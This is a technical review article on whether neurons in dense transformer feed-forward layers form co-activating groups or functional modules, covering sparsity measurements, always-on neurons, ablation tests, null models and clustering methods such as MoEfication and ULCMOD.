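# Groups of co-activating neurons in dense transformer feed-forward layers: evidence and value for interpretability

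## Feed-forward layers, neurons and what counts as a module

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector, and passes these vectors through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward layer (FFN or MLP) then processes each token separately through one wide hidden layer. Feed-forward layers contain two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, according to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020).

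A neuron is a hidden unit of a feed-forward layer. A dense model computes every neuron for every token. A mixture-of-experts model has several blocks of feed-forward neurons, called experts, and a small router that switches on only a few blocks for each token. A dense layer is not designed with such divisions, so the question is whether training still produces groups of neurons that work as units.

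Some of the disagreement about this arises because "modular" covers at least four different claims. Knowing exactly what one neuron contributes helps to tell them apart.

### The layer as a sum over neurons

The usual description of a feed-forward layer has three steps: multiply the token's vector by a matrix, apply a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiply by a second matrix. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, write the same calculation neuron by neuron. Leaving out constant terms, it is

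FFN(x) = Σᵢ σ(wᵢ · x) vᵢ

Here x is the vector for the current token. The product wᵢ · x measures how far x points in the direction of the input weights wᵢ, and the function σ turns that measurement into a single number, the neuron's activation. The neuron then adds its output vector vᵢ, scaled by the activation, to the result. The input weights therefore determine when the neuron is active, and the output vector determines what it does when active. The equation does not require neurons with similar input weights to have similar output vectors.

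In older models, σ is usually the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron therefore adds its vector only when it is active.

Geva and colleagues studied both halves of the pair in a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer. They sampled 160 neurons and showed human annotators the 25 texts that activated each one most. The annotators found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 patterns on average. One neuron in the last layer was most active on text about television shows. On the output side, the researchers converted each vᵢ into a ranking of possible next words. The output vector of one neuron in layer 15 ranked "part" first, and "part" was the next word in 92% of the 50 texts that activated the neuron most. Output vectors can also lower a word's ranking. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2024), in *Neurons in Large Language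 Models*, found neurons in the OPT family of models that fire only on one token or a few variants of it. For over 80% of these, the output vector points away from the token that triggers the neuron.

The layer's output, however, is the sum of its neurons' contributions, and that sum can differ from all of them. Geva and colleagues took 4,000 random stretches of text and compared the layer's top-ranked word with each neuron's. In every layer, the layer's top word matched none of the neurons' top words in at least about 68% of cases. This is a good reason to study neurons jointly, but it is not yet evidence of organised groups, since a sum of many unrelated vectors would also tend to have a top word that none of them has alone.

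### Gated neurons

Most current models use a slightly different layer. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested versions in which each neuron has two sets of input weights, and two of them, SwiGLU and GEGLU, gave the best predictions. In the SwiGLU version the activation of neuron i is

aᵢ = Swish(gᵢ · x) × (uᵢ · x), where Swish(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

and the layer's output is still the sum of aᵢvᵢ. The first factor acts as a gate on the second. Because the extra weights cost parameters, Shazeer cut the number of neurons by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048 per layer, to keep the comparison fair. The PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families all adopted SwiGLU, as *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) recounts, while Google's Gemma models use GEGLU, which replaces Swish with a similar smooth curve.

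The change matters for finding groups, firstly because "off" no longer has a clear meaning. Swish equals zero only when its input is exactly zero. As its input becomes more negative, it falls to about −0.28 and then rises back towards zero. A gated neuron's activation is therefore almost never exactly zero, so any count of "active" neurons depends on a threshold the researcher must choose.

Activations can also be negative. If a neuron's gate input is 2 and its other input is −3, its activation is Swish(2) × (−3) ≈ 1.76 × (−3) ≈ −5.3, so the neuron adds a vector pointing the opposite way from vᵢ. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) describes a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose output vector promotes the word "again". On 67.7% of tokens, the gate input was positive and the other input was negative, so the neuron suppressed "again". When both inputs were negative, about 17% of the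 time, the activation was positive, and the largest activations came where "again" was a plausible next word, such as after "once".

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, treat every gated neuron as two features, one for each sign of its activation. When strongly active, the neuron responds to the direction uᵢ + gᵢ if uᵢ · x is positive and to uᵢ − gᵢ if it is negative, and these two directions are nearly perpendicular. A method that records the size of an activation but not its sign will group together inputs on which the neuron had opposite effects.

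### Why start from neurons at all

A list of 4,096 activations is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, and one can describe it using any set of axes. This raises the question of why the neurons' own axes should matter more than others.

In some parts of a transformer, the choice of axes matters little or not at all. One example is the residual stream, a running sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of earlier layers, from which each layer takes its input. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out that rotating the residual stream, and adjusting every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, did this to a 200-million-parameter model, after replacing its normalisation step with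 one that doesn't depend on the choice of axes. The rotation barely changed the loss, which was about 3.02 nats beforehand.

The same trick fails inside the feed-forward layer, because σ acts on each neuron separately. If two ReLU neurons receive the inputs (1, −1), they output (1, 0). If the inputs are first rotated by 45 degrees, they become (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). In general, no change to the next matrix can correct this difference for all inputs. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call axes that the architecture singles out in this way a privileged basis, and they reserve the word "neuron" for such axes.

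In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units that accounts for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They needed roughly 100 times fewer feed-forward neurons than coordinates of the same layers' outputs.

Still, a privileged axis need not be meaningful. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions, and this is possible because most features are rarely present at the same time. Researchers disagree about how far this undermines neurons, or groups of them, as units of explanation.

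The residual stream's axes are not completely arbitrary in practice. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, matched each unit of one language model with its most correlated unit in another. The average correlation was 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap was small but appeared in all 12 pairs of models. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah suspect that the axes are not arbitrary because the optimiser used in training adjusts each coordinate separately.

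Shuffling the neurons in the hidden layer, along with their weights, does not change what the layer computes, so neuron 17 is no closer to neuron 18 than to neuron 3,000. Zhang and colleagues draw an analogy with the brain, where neurons with the same function cluster in one region. An anatomist can start from location when looking for groups, but neurons in a feed-forward layer have no meaningful location. Any grouping therefore depends on the method used to produce it, and most clustering methods return groups even when the layer has none.

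### Four claims behind one word

In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) write that modularity, like beauty in art, is something everybody thinks is important but nobody can define exactly. For feed-forward neurons, "modularity" can mean any of the following.

One claim is that certain neurons co-activate, meaning they fire together. Co-activation concerns only when neurons are active, not their output vectors.

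A different claim is that certain neurons are wired together. *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) defines modularity this way, as dense connections within a module and sparse connections between modules. Neurons in the same feed-forward layer have no connections to each other, so the definition needs adapting. "Wired together" could mean, for example, that neurons have similar input weights, similar output vectors, or strong connections to the same neurons in other layers. These criteria can group neurons differently.

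People also call a group of neurons a module when they all respond to the same named function, such as French text or factual recall. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) calls a system modular when its functional specialization is very pronounced. The usual measure of specialization is selectivity, or how much more a neuron responds to one kind of input than to others. Zhang and colleagues, for example, count a neuron as specialized if its activation distinguishes well between two senses of a word.

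The most demanding claim is that removing the neurons affects only one function. Testing it requires ablation, which replaces a neuron's activation with a fixed value (zero, or its average over some dataset) to see how the model's output changes. A group is necessary if removing it changes the output, and sufficient if keeping it and removing everything else preserves the output. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) takes its standard from neuroscience, where the strongest evidence is a double dissociation, in which damage to one brain area impairs one function and spares a second, while damage to another area does the reverse.

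The easier claims do not imply the last one. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) shows that wiring can be strongly modular while the modules are only weakly specialised. The study used small networks made of two densely connected halves with adjustable wiring between them. Each half saw its own handwritten digit, and the halves needed to exchange only about one bit to solve the task. They were only weakly specialised even when the standard measure of modularity was above 0.4, where the maximum for two equal halves is 0.5. Specialisation rose sharply only when almost no connections between the halves remained. These were toy recurrent networks with 25 neurons in each half, so they provide little evidence about how often this happens in a transformer.

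Selectivity can also be a misleading sign of modularity. Saha and colleagues trained recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks and examined two tasks with no shared computational requirements. In one network, 30% of the neurons were specialised for one of the two tasks. But removing the neurons assigned to each task harmed the other task enough to outweigh the selective effect, and their index of double dissociation was 0.00. In a second network with a different activation function, where 74% of neurons were specialised, the index was 0.59.

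### Firing together without working together

A made-up layer with four neurons is enough to illustrate co-activation. Let p be a vector that makes French words more likely to come next, and let q be a vector that makes a plural verb more likely ("are" rather than "is").

| Neuron | Active on | Output vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | French text | p |
| 2 | French text, always exactly as strongly as neuron 1 | −p |
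| 3 | regular plural nouns, such as "dogs" | q |
| 4 | irregular plural nouns, such as "children" | q |

Neurons 1 and 2 are perfectly co-active, and both are perfectly selective for French. Whenever they fire with strength a, they add ap − ap = 0. Removing the pair changes nothing on any token, in French or otherwise. (Removing neuron 1 alone does change the output, because −ap then has nothing to cancel it. Ablating neurons one at a time would therefore mark both as important.)

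Neurons 3 and 4 are never active on the same token, so a method based on co-activation would put them in separate groups. But removing both eliminates the layer's whole contribution to plural agreement and affects nothing else, which makes them the better candidate for a module. Grouping neurons by input weights finds the first pair, while grouping them by output vectors finds the second.

A trained network probably contains few pairs of neurons that cancel exactly, since such a pair would waste both neurons. But partial cancellation also makes co-activation an unreliable guide to a pair's combined output. If two neurons both fire with strength a and have output vectors of length 1 at an angle θ, their combined output has length a√(2 + 2cos θ). This length is 2a when the vectors point the same way, about 1.4a when they are perpendicular, and close to zero when they point in nearly opposite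 directions, but the co-activation data are identical in all three cases.

Here, a group is any set of neurons that a method puts together, regardless of its function. A module is a group that the removal test has shown to support one function and not others.

### What to compare against

Each of the four claims also needs its own null model, a comparison that shows the results the method would give if there were no structure to find.

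The co-activation expected by chance depends on how often each neuron fires. Two unrelated neurons that are each active on half of all tokens will fire together on a quarter of them, while two that are each active on 2% of tokens will fire together on only 4 in 10,000. Shuffling each neuron's activations across tokens preserves these rates but removes all other structure. Without a correction like this, the few neurons that are active on nearly every input will seem to be grouped with every other neuron. Exceeding the shuffled baseline is still only weak evidence of a module, since any two neurons that both respond to punctuation will do so.

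For wiring, the standard measure has a null model built in. It is

Q = (1/M) Σ (Aᵢⱼ − Pᵢⱼ), summed over pairs of neurons in the same group

where M is the number of connections, Aᵢⱼ is 1 if neurons i and j are connected and 0 otherwise, and Pᵢⱼ is the chance of a connection if one rewired the network at random while keeping each neuron's number of connections.

For named functions, the choice of null can change the conclusion. Zhang and colleagues divided the neurons of T5, a dense model, into expert-sized blocks and tested which blocks contained more specialised neurons than chance would predict. For word senses, 33.8% of the blocks passed, compared with 1.6% of randomly drawn blocks in an untrained network and 25.2% of randomly drawn blocks in the trained network. The last figure is high because the same neurons tend to be good at many word senses at once, which violates an assumption of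 the statistical test. The evidence is much better for tasks such as judging sentiment, where 12.0% of blocks passed, compared with 0.7% of random blocks.

The obvious control for removing a group is to ablate random groups of the same size, preferably ones that are about as active. That control is too weak when the group was found by a search, because a search can succeed by exploiting chance patterns. Béna and Goodman (2021) trained masks that keep a small share of a network's weights and set the rest to zero. Training such masks can produce subnetworks that perform well even in an untrained network, so before drawing conclusions, they checked that masks from trained networks performed substantially better than masks from untrained ones.

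## How many neurons are active at once

A group of neurons can switch on and off together only if its members are off some of the time. Any claim about such groups therefore depends on activation sparsity, meaning that only a small share of neurons is active, or matters, on a given token.

### Counting zeros in ReLU models

In a ReLU model, an inactive neuron outputs exactly zero, so sparsity can be measured by counting nonzero activations. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2023) trained T5-Base, a language model with 24 feed-forward layers of 3,072 neurons each, and tracked the share of activations that were nonzero. It began at about 50%, since random weights give positive and negative inputs equally often. By the end of training it averaged 2.7%, or about 83 neurons per layer, and individual layers ranged from 1.1% to 12.0%. The shares were nearly identical on text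 outside the training set. An image model, ViT-B/16, ended at 6.3% with ReLU in place of its usual smooth activation function, a change that lowered its accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

Different tokens activate different neurons, so the 3% average does not come from one fixed set that fires every time. Groups of neurons that switch on and off between tokens would require at least this. Li and colleagues ran 409,600 tokens through a T5 model and recorded how often each neuron in the first layer fired. A few fired on around half of the tokens, 93.5% fired on fewer than one token in ten, and every neuron fired at least once.

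Larger models had a smaller percentage of their neurons active. In a 32-layer T5, many of the middle layers had fewer than 1% active. Widening the layers without changing anything else lowered the percentage of active neurons but raised their number.

### Where the sparsity comes from

Image models develop sparse activations even when their training data is randomised. Li and colleagues ran these experiments to test whether sparsity depends on structure in the data. It might, because any given sentence involves few of the things a model knows about, so few neurons need to respond. They trained models on random labels, and then on images made of random pixels, and in both cases every layer ended with fewer than 10% of its neurons active. They also trained a model on an endless supply of new random images with random labels, so that it could not memorise them. Some middle layers then had between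 10% and 20% of their neurons active, still far below the initial 50%.

Their tentative alternative is that training itself pushes activations down from the start. The argument is short for a network whose last layer is a sum of neurons. Write aⱼ for the activation of neuron j, vⱼ for its output vector and y for the target, and take the squared error ½‖Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ − y‖². For an active neuron i, the derivative of the error with respect to aᵢ is

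vᵢ · (Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ − y)

At the start of training, the output vectors are random, centred on zero, and unrelated to each other and to the target. Every term of the derivative therefore averages to zero except the neuron's own, aᵢ‖vᵢ‖², which is positive, so gradient descent lowers aᵢ. An active neuron whose output vector is still random only adds noise, and turning it down reduces the error. Li and colleagues prove a similar result for cross-entropy, the loss that language models usually train on. The proof covers only the beginning of training, because the output vectors soon become related to the target.

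A network becomes sparse even when its data have no structure, so sparsity alone does not show that the network is organised.

### Dead neurons and differences between layers

A count of inactive neurons also includes any that never fire. Voita and colleagues looked for these "dead" neurons in the OPT models, which use ReLU and range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. On more than 20 million tokens of varied text, over 70% of the neurons in some layers of the largest model never fired. The dead neurons were concentrated in the first half of the network, and in the layers with the most dead neurons, the remaining neurons also fired least often. Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers detect shallow patterns, such as particular words, which are few enough for a wide layer to have a separate neuron for each. Some neurons that look dead may respond to something too rare to appear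 in the sample.

Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, distinguished neurons that rarely fire from those that never do. In a model with six layers of 32,768 neurons, they counted the neurons that fired on a single token, at least once in a sequence of 512 tokens, and at least once in a batch of 16 sequences.

| Layer | One token | One sequence | 16 sequences |
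|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% |
| Second | 6.8% | 71.7% | 79.3% |
| Last | 3.0% | 58.0% | 95.6% |

The first and last layers look about equally sparse on a single token, but their activity across tokens is very different. In the first layer, the active neurons come from the same small pool, and many of them fire on a large share of tokens. In the last layer, almost every neuron fires sometimes, but most fire rarely. Only the last layer resembles a large set of parts with just a few in use on each token.

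Most of the first layer's neurons turned off during training, probably not by accident. Few turned off in the first 8,000 steps, when the learning rate peaked and an oversized update was most likely to disable a neuron. Wild and Anderson took the neurons that were inactive 50,000 steps into a million-step run and held them at zero from then on, and found no statistical difference in accuracy. When they held the same fraction of randomly chosen neurons at zero, performance collapsed. Dead neurons can make a layer look sparse even if no neuron turns on for some inputs and off for others. For example, a layer with 70% of its neurons dead and the other 30% always on would be 70% sparse.

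### What replaces the count in gated models

Gated neurons' activations are almost never exactly zero, so counting zeros does not show how many neurons are inactive. Counting only positive activations would miss the large negative ones. *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (2025) presents evidence that, in one subpopulation of neurons, negative inputs to the activation function matter specifically for syntax.

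Researchers therefore ask how many neurons they can switch off before the predictions suffer. The simplest procedure is top-k sparsification. On each token, one ranks a layer's neurons by the size of their activations, ignoring sign, keeps the strongest k and sets the rest to zero:

FFNₖ(x) = Σ aᵢvᵢ, summed over the k neurons with the largest |aᵢ|

One then measures how much the loss rises. (Li and colleagues had also used this rule during training. T5 models limited to the 64 strongest neurons per layer came close to ordinary ones.)

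The number of neurons needed depends on how much degradation one tolerates and how the neurons are ranked. The top-k rule ignores the length of a neuron's output vector. But a neuron's contribution has length |aᵢ|‖vᵢ‖, so a weakly active neuron with a long output vector can add more than a strongly active one with a short vector. A better ranking might need fewer neurons, so these measurements are upper limits.

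Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, used a closely related rule that keeps the fewest neurons whose activations add up to a chosen fraction of the layer's total. They then measured the largest share of neurons they could zero while the model kept 99% of its accuracy, averaged over nine tasks. For Llama 3.1 8B it was 52%. In the Gemma 3 family it rose steadily, from 50% at 1 billion parameters to 74% at 27 billion. The trend was less regular in Qwen2.5, where the share was 72% for the 14-billion model and 66% for the 32-billion one. The figures also varied considerably from task to task.

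These dense models need between a quarter and a little over half of their neurons, whereas T5 had about 3% active. Neurons needed and neurons active are different measures, but the gap is large enough to matter. If a token needs half of the neurons in a layer, it is much less natural to picture a few groups switching on while the rest of the layer stays inactive.

### A smaller share of a larger number

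Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model rather than a dense one. For each token, the router selects experts containing a total of 4,096 neurons in each layer. Keeping the strongest 320 (7.8%) and zeroing the rest raised the loss by 2.9%. At a loss of 2 nats per token, that increase would typically lower the probability of the correct token by about 6%. Tigges and colleagues also found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are in the top or bottom 3% of their range. They take this, together with their success in describing single neurons in words, as evidence that neurons are a workable unit of analysis.

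The 7.8% figure does not carry over to dense models, because it describes a selection among neurons in experts the router had already chosen. The experiment also left the model's shared expert, a block that runs on every token, untouched. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) calculates that including the shared expert raises the share of neurons kept to about 18%. If all the active neurons are ranked together, keeping 12% gives the same rise in loss.

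The same post reports a broader test on 23 open models, 17 of them dense. The test allowed loss to rise by 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed per token. In all four dense families, the share of neurons needed fell as models grew, for example from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3, but the number rose. The last column below gives the rise per doubling of parameters, since the families cover very different ranges of size.

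| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise | Rise per doubling of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× | about 1.6× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× | about 1.5× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× | about 1.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× | about 1.2× |

The Gemma 3 result follows from the total number of neurons growing 36-fold while the share needed fell by less than half. Much of the increase comes from added layers. By Szatkowski and colleagues' measure, the neurons needed in each layer rise only from about 3,400 to 5,600 between the 1-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter Gemma models, while the number of layers rises from 26 to 62.

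As models grow, a smaller share of their neurons is active on any one token, so more of the neurons can be skipped to speed the model up. But the number of active neurons rises, which makes it harder to explain a prediction by listing the neurons behind it. For the largest Gemma 3 model, the list has about 4,600 entries in each layer, far too many to read. A single behaviour can need far fewer neurons than the whole prediction, as Arora and colleagues found for subject–verb agreement. If the 286,000 neurons came in groups of a hundred, there would be 2,860 groups to understand. That is a good reason to want groups, but it isn't evidence that they exist.

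### Always-on neurons

Some neurons are strongly active or influential on a large share of inputs, regardless of topic. *Darkness Visible* (2026) describes seven neurons in layer 11 of a language model that each fire on more than 75% of tokens.

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, defined always-on neurons by influence. They used gradients to estimate how much each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B affected the prediction, a method called attribution, and picked the five most important neurons in each layer on each of about ten million prompts. Seventeen neurons were in the top five for their layer on more than 20% of prompts. Each layer has 14,336 neurons, so if all were equally likely to be picked, each would be in the top five on about 0.035% of prompts.

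Even a few such neurons can ruin a grouping. Suppose that, over ten million prompts, neuron A is on the list for 20% of them and neurons B, C and D for 0.1% each. If A and B are unrelated, they will still appear together about 2,000 times. C and D would appear together about 10 times by chance, so if they do so 500 times, they are clearly related, yet the raw count ranks A and B higher. Correcting for chance reverses the order. With (observed − expected) / √expected as a rough score, A and B get 0, and C and D get about 155. Shilov and colleagues used a correction of this kind and also removed the 17 always-on neurons from the resulting groups.

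Ablation has a similar problem, because removing an always-on neuron can damage everything at once. The most extreme examples are the "keystone neurons" that Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*. They gave models four prompts, covering general knowledge, mathematics, coding and multilingual tasks, and looked for neurons that were among the most active on all four. They then zeroed more and more of these neurons until the model broke down. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, zeroing 90 of them cut accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU from 71% to zero, along with all accuracy on mathematics, coding and multilingual tasks. Zeroing 90 random neurons left MMLU accuracy at 71%. For most models, sets found with entirely different prompts overlapped by 80% to 95%, so the choice of prompts made little difference.

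Ji and colleagues use "neuron" more broadly than usual, counting every row or column of the weight matrices, including those in attention layers, so their 90 are not all feed-forward neurons. The random control also sometimes did harm, cutting Qwen3-8B's mathematics accuracy from 94% to 64%, though this is still clearly different from total collapse. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (Qin, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) also reports that altering a handful of neurons can cripple a model's language abilities.

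Keystone neurons are active together and the model cannot function without them, but they are not a module, because removing them destroys all of the model's abilities. If a supposed "French group" included one, removing the group would destroy the model's French along with everything else, and a researcher who tested only French would wrongly conclude that the group was specific to French. Keeping only the French group can also mislead. If the always-on neurons were removed with the rest, the model would fail at French even if the group did all the French-specific work. Shilov and colleagues therefore leave the always-on neurons running when they test whether a group is sufficient.

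The neurons set aside here can still carry information. The seven in *Darkness Visible* fire much more readily on some classes of token than on others. When Ji and colleagues replaced the activations of keystone neurons with their average values instead of zero, Llama still collapsed, so these neurons do more than supply a constant.

### Why counts cannot show groups

Two layers can have the same average number of active neurons even if one has groups of co-activating neurons and the other has none. For example, a layer of 4,096 neurons could be as modular in its firing as possible, with 32 blocks of 128 neurons and exactly one block firing on each token. Another layer of the same size could have no groups, with each neuron firing independently on a random 1/32 of tokens. In both layers, every neuron fires equally often, and an average of 128 neurons (3.1%) are active per token.

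If each neuron in the last layer of Wild and Anderson's model fired on a random 3% of tokens, practically all of them would fire at least once in a sequence of 512 tokens, but only 58% did. Co-activating groups might explain this gap, but it would also appear if some neurons fired much more often than others, or if each neuron responded to its own topic independently of the others.

The two imaginary layers differ only in which neurons are active together. In the layer with blocks, two neurons from the same block are active together on 3.1% of tokens, and neurons from different blocks are never active together. In the independent layer, every pair is active together on about 0.1% of tokens.

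## Groups found by clustering activations

Neurons in a layer fire together to different degrees, and often for uninteresting reasons, so a record of which neurons fire on which tokens does not immediately reveal clear groups. To find groups, researchers choose a score for how closely neurons fire together and an algorithm that uses the scores to sort neurons into groups, and both choices affect the result.

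### The co-activation graph

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *MoEfication*, used one of the simplest scores. For neurons i and j in a ReLU layer, it is

cᵢⱼ = Σₓ aᵢ(x) aⱼ(x), summed over the inputs x on which both activations are positive

They built a graph in which each neuron is a node and cᵢⱼ is the weight of the link between neurons i and j. They then divided it into groups of 32 neurons with an algorithm designed to minimize the total weight of the links between groups. The algorithm first merges strongly linked neurons into "super neurons", which makes the graph small enough to search. It then repeatedly splits this smaller graph in half, swapping super neurons between the halves whenever a swap lowers the weight of the cut links. Finally, it breaks the super neurons into individual neurons and continues swapping those. In T5-Large, this divided each layer's 4,096 neurons into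 128 groups.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues grouped neurons to make models faster, and T5 models kept over 95% of their performance while using only 10% to 30% of their feed-forward parameters. They also argued that the co-activation graph divides naturally into groups, because links between groups made up only a small share of the total. On a sentiment dataset, that share was below 0.1% in every layer of T5's decoder, the half of the model that generates the output.

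That figure is hard to interpret. Suppose 96 neurons fire equally strongly on one input. They would fill at least three groups of 32, so about two thirds of the links between them would cross groups. T5-Large averaged about 100 active neurons per layer on this dataset. A share below 0.001 therefore suggests either that the decoder layers were much sparser than average or that a few very strong neurons supplied nearly all the weight. The second explanation is quite possible, because the score multiplies activations. A pair that fires together once, with strengths of 10 and 10, scores the same as a pair that fires together a hundred times with strengths of 1 and 1.

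### Correcting for popular neurons

A bigger flaw is that the score favours any neuron that fires often, not only the always-on ones. The table shows two pairs of neurons over 10,000 tokens. It treats each activation as 0 or 1, so the raw score is the number of tokens on which both neurons fire. As before, z = (observed − expected) / √expected corrects for chance.

| Pair | Tokens each neuron fires on | Tokens shared | Expected by chance | z |
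|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2,000 | 420 | 400 | 1 |
| C and D | 100 | 30 | 1 | 29 |

If two neurons fire on nᵢ and nⱼ of N tokens, they would be expected to fire together on nᵢnⱼ/N tokens by chance. The raw score is 14 times as high for A and B as for C and D, although nearly all of A and B's overlap is due to chance.

A graph built from raw scores will therefore tend to group neurons that are often active. The groups in *MoEfication* are consistent with this. When a small T5 model ran on a fifth of its groups at a time, it used some groups for more than 80% of inputs and others for fewer than 10%. Inputs that shared a frequently used group had little in common, while inputs that shared a rarely used group resembled each other.

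Shilov and colleagues built a graph connecting neurons that influence the same predictions. They kept a link only if z was at least 8 and the two neurons appeared together on at least five prompts. The z threshold has to be high because a layer of 4,096 neurons has 8.4 million pairs, so a cutoff of z = 3 would let through roughly 11,000 pairs by chance alone. The five-prompt minimum is needed because very rare neurons can have an enormous z after appearing together only once. If two neurons each appear on 10 of ten million prompts, a single prompt in common gives z ≈ 316.

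A weak relationship can also produce a high z-score if there are enough tokens. With a hundred times as many tokens, A and B would share 42,000, compared with the 40,000 expected by chance, giving z = 10. They would still overlap only 5% more than unrelated neurons do.

The correction also does not remove the effect of topic. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 tokens are computer code, and that two neurons each fire on a random half of the code tokens and on nothing else. They share about 250 tokens where the formula predicts 25, so z = 45, higher than for C and D. Yet within code the two neurons fire independently. The z-score is high because both respond to code, so it is little evidence that they work together.

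### Sorting neurons and texts at the same time

In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) sort neurons and texts together, pairing each group of neurons with the texts on which it is especially active. Their method, ULCMOD, covers all of a model's layers at once. They call these groups modules before any test of what happens when one is removed.

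They started with 8,400 instructions, 1,200 from each of seven categories such as coding, mathematics and translation, and used 7,000 of them to find the groups. For each neuron and each text, they averaged the absolute value of the neuron's activation over all tokens. They then rescaled each neuron's averages to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one across texts. This largely corrects for popularity, since a neuron that is equally active on every text no longer stands out.

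The result is a large table with a row for each neuron and a column for each text. ULCMOD divides it into K groups, each with a set of neurons Uₖ and a set of texts Sₖ, and every neuron and every text must belong to exactly one group. It looks for the division with the highest value of

L = ξ × B, where B = K / Σₖ (1 / |Uₖ||Sₖ|)

Here ξ is the average of the table entries whose neuron and text are in the same group. It is high when neurons are unusually active on their own group's texts. B is a balance score, the harmonic mean of the groups' sizes, where a group's size is its number of neurons times its number of texts. Without B, the search could produce one huge group and many tiny ones.

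The search starts from a rough grouping, for example from k-means, a standard method that assigns each item to the cluster with the nearest average. It then moves each neuron in turn to the group that gives the highest L, and does the same for the texts with the neuron groups held fixed. It repeats these two steps until nothing moves. No step lowers L, but the search may stop at a division that isn't the best overall.

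The balance score, B, strongly affects the outcome. For 100 neurons and 100 texts, a division into two groups of 50 neurons and 50 texts each has B = 2,500. If the true division were 95 neurons with 95 texts and 5 neurons with 5 texts, its B would be about 50, and ULCMOD would choose it over the even split only if its ξ were about 50 times higher.

Yu and colleagues compared ULCMOD with five other clustering methods on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The table shows results for ULCMOD and four of the other methods on the 7-billion-parameter model with 20 groups, with B and L in millions. The spectral methods first compress the similarities into a few coordinates, and co-clustering clusters neurons and texts at the same time.

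| Method | ξ | B | L | Accuracy in predicting a text's category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 79.3% |
| Mini-batch k-means | 0.91 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 79.9% |
| Spectral clustering | 0.83 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 77.3% |
| Spectral co-clustering | 0.63 | 6.8 | 4.3 | 77.8% |
| ULCMOD | 1.01 | 8.9 | 9.0 | 81.8% |

ULCMOD scores over 20 times higher than k-means on L, but its ξ is only 12% higher. Almost the whole gap comes from balance, which k-means does not optimize. Dividing the model's 530,432 feed-forward neurons into 20 exactly equal groups would give B ≈ 9.3 million. ULCMOD's B of 8.9 million means that its groups are nearly equal in size, and there is little reason to expect a model's real functions to be equal in size.

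The last column, which Yu and colleagues call informativeness, is a fairer test because no method optimises for it. They describe each text by the average activation of each of the K groups of neurons, train a linear classifier to predict the text's category from these averages, and measure its accuracy on the 1,400 texts they had set aside. Guessing would be right about 14% of the time. ULCMOD came first in every comparison. With the 7-billion-parameter model, its lead over the next-best method was 7.5 percentage points for 5 groups and 1.9 points for 20.

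The comparison does not include random groups as a baseline. The averages of 20 random groups would still be 20 different summaries of the same activations, and a classifier may be able to identify the category from small differences between them. So it is unclear how much of the 81.8% depends on having found the right groups.

### What averaging over a text hides

ULCMOD's averages also don't show which tokens a neuron fired on. For example, one neuron might fire only on brackets in code and another only on variable names. They would never fire on the same token, but both would have high averages on code and low averages everywhere else, so ULCMOD would treat them as strongly co-active. Two neurons in the same layer that never fire on the same token never contribute to the same output of that layer. They might still serve a common purpose, but a text-level average cannot show whether they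 do.

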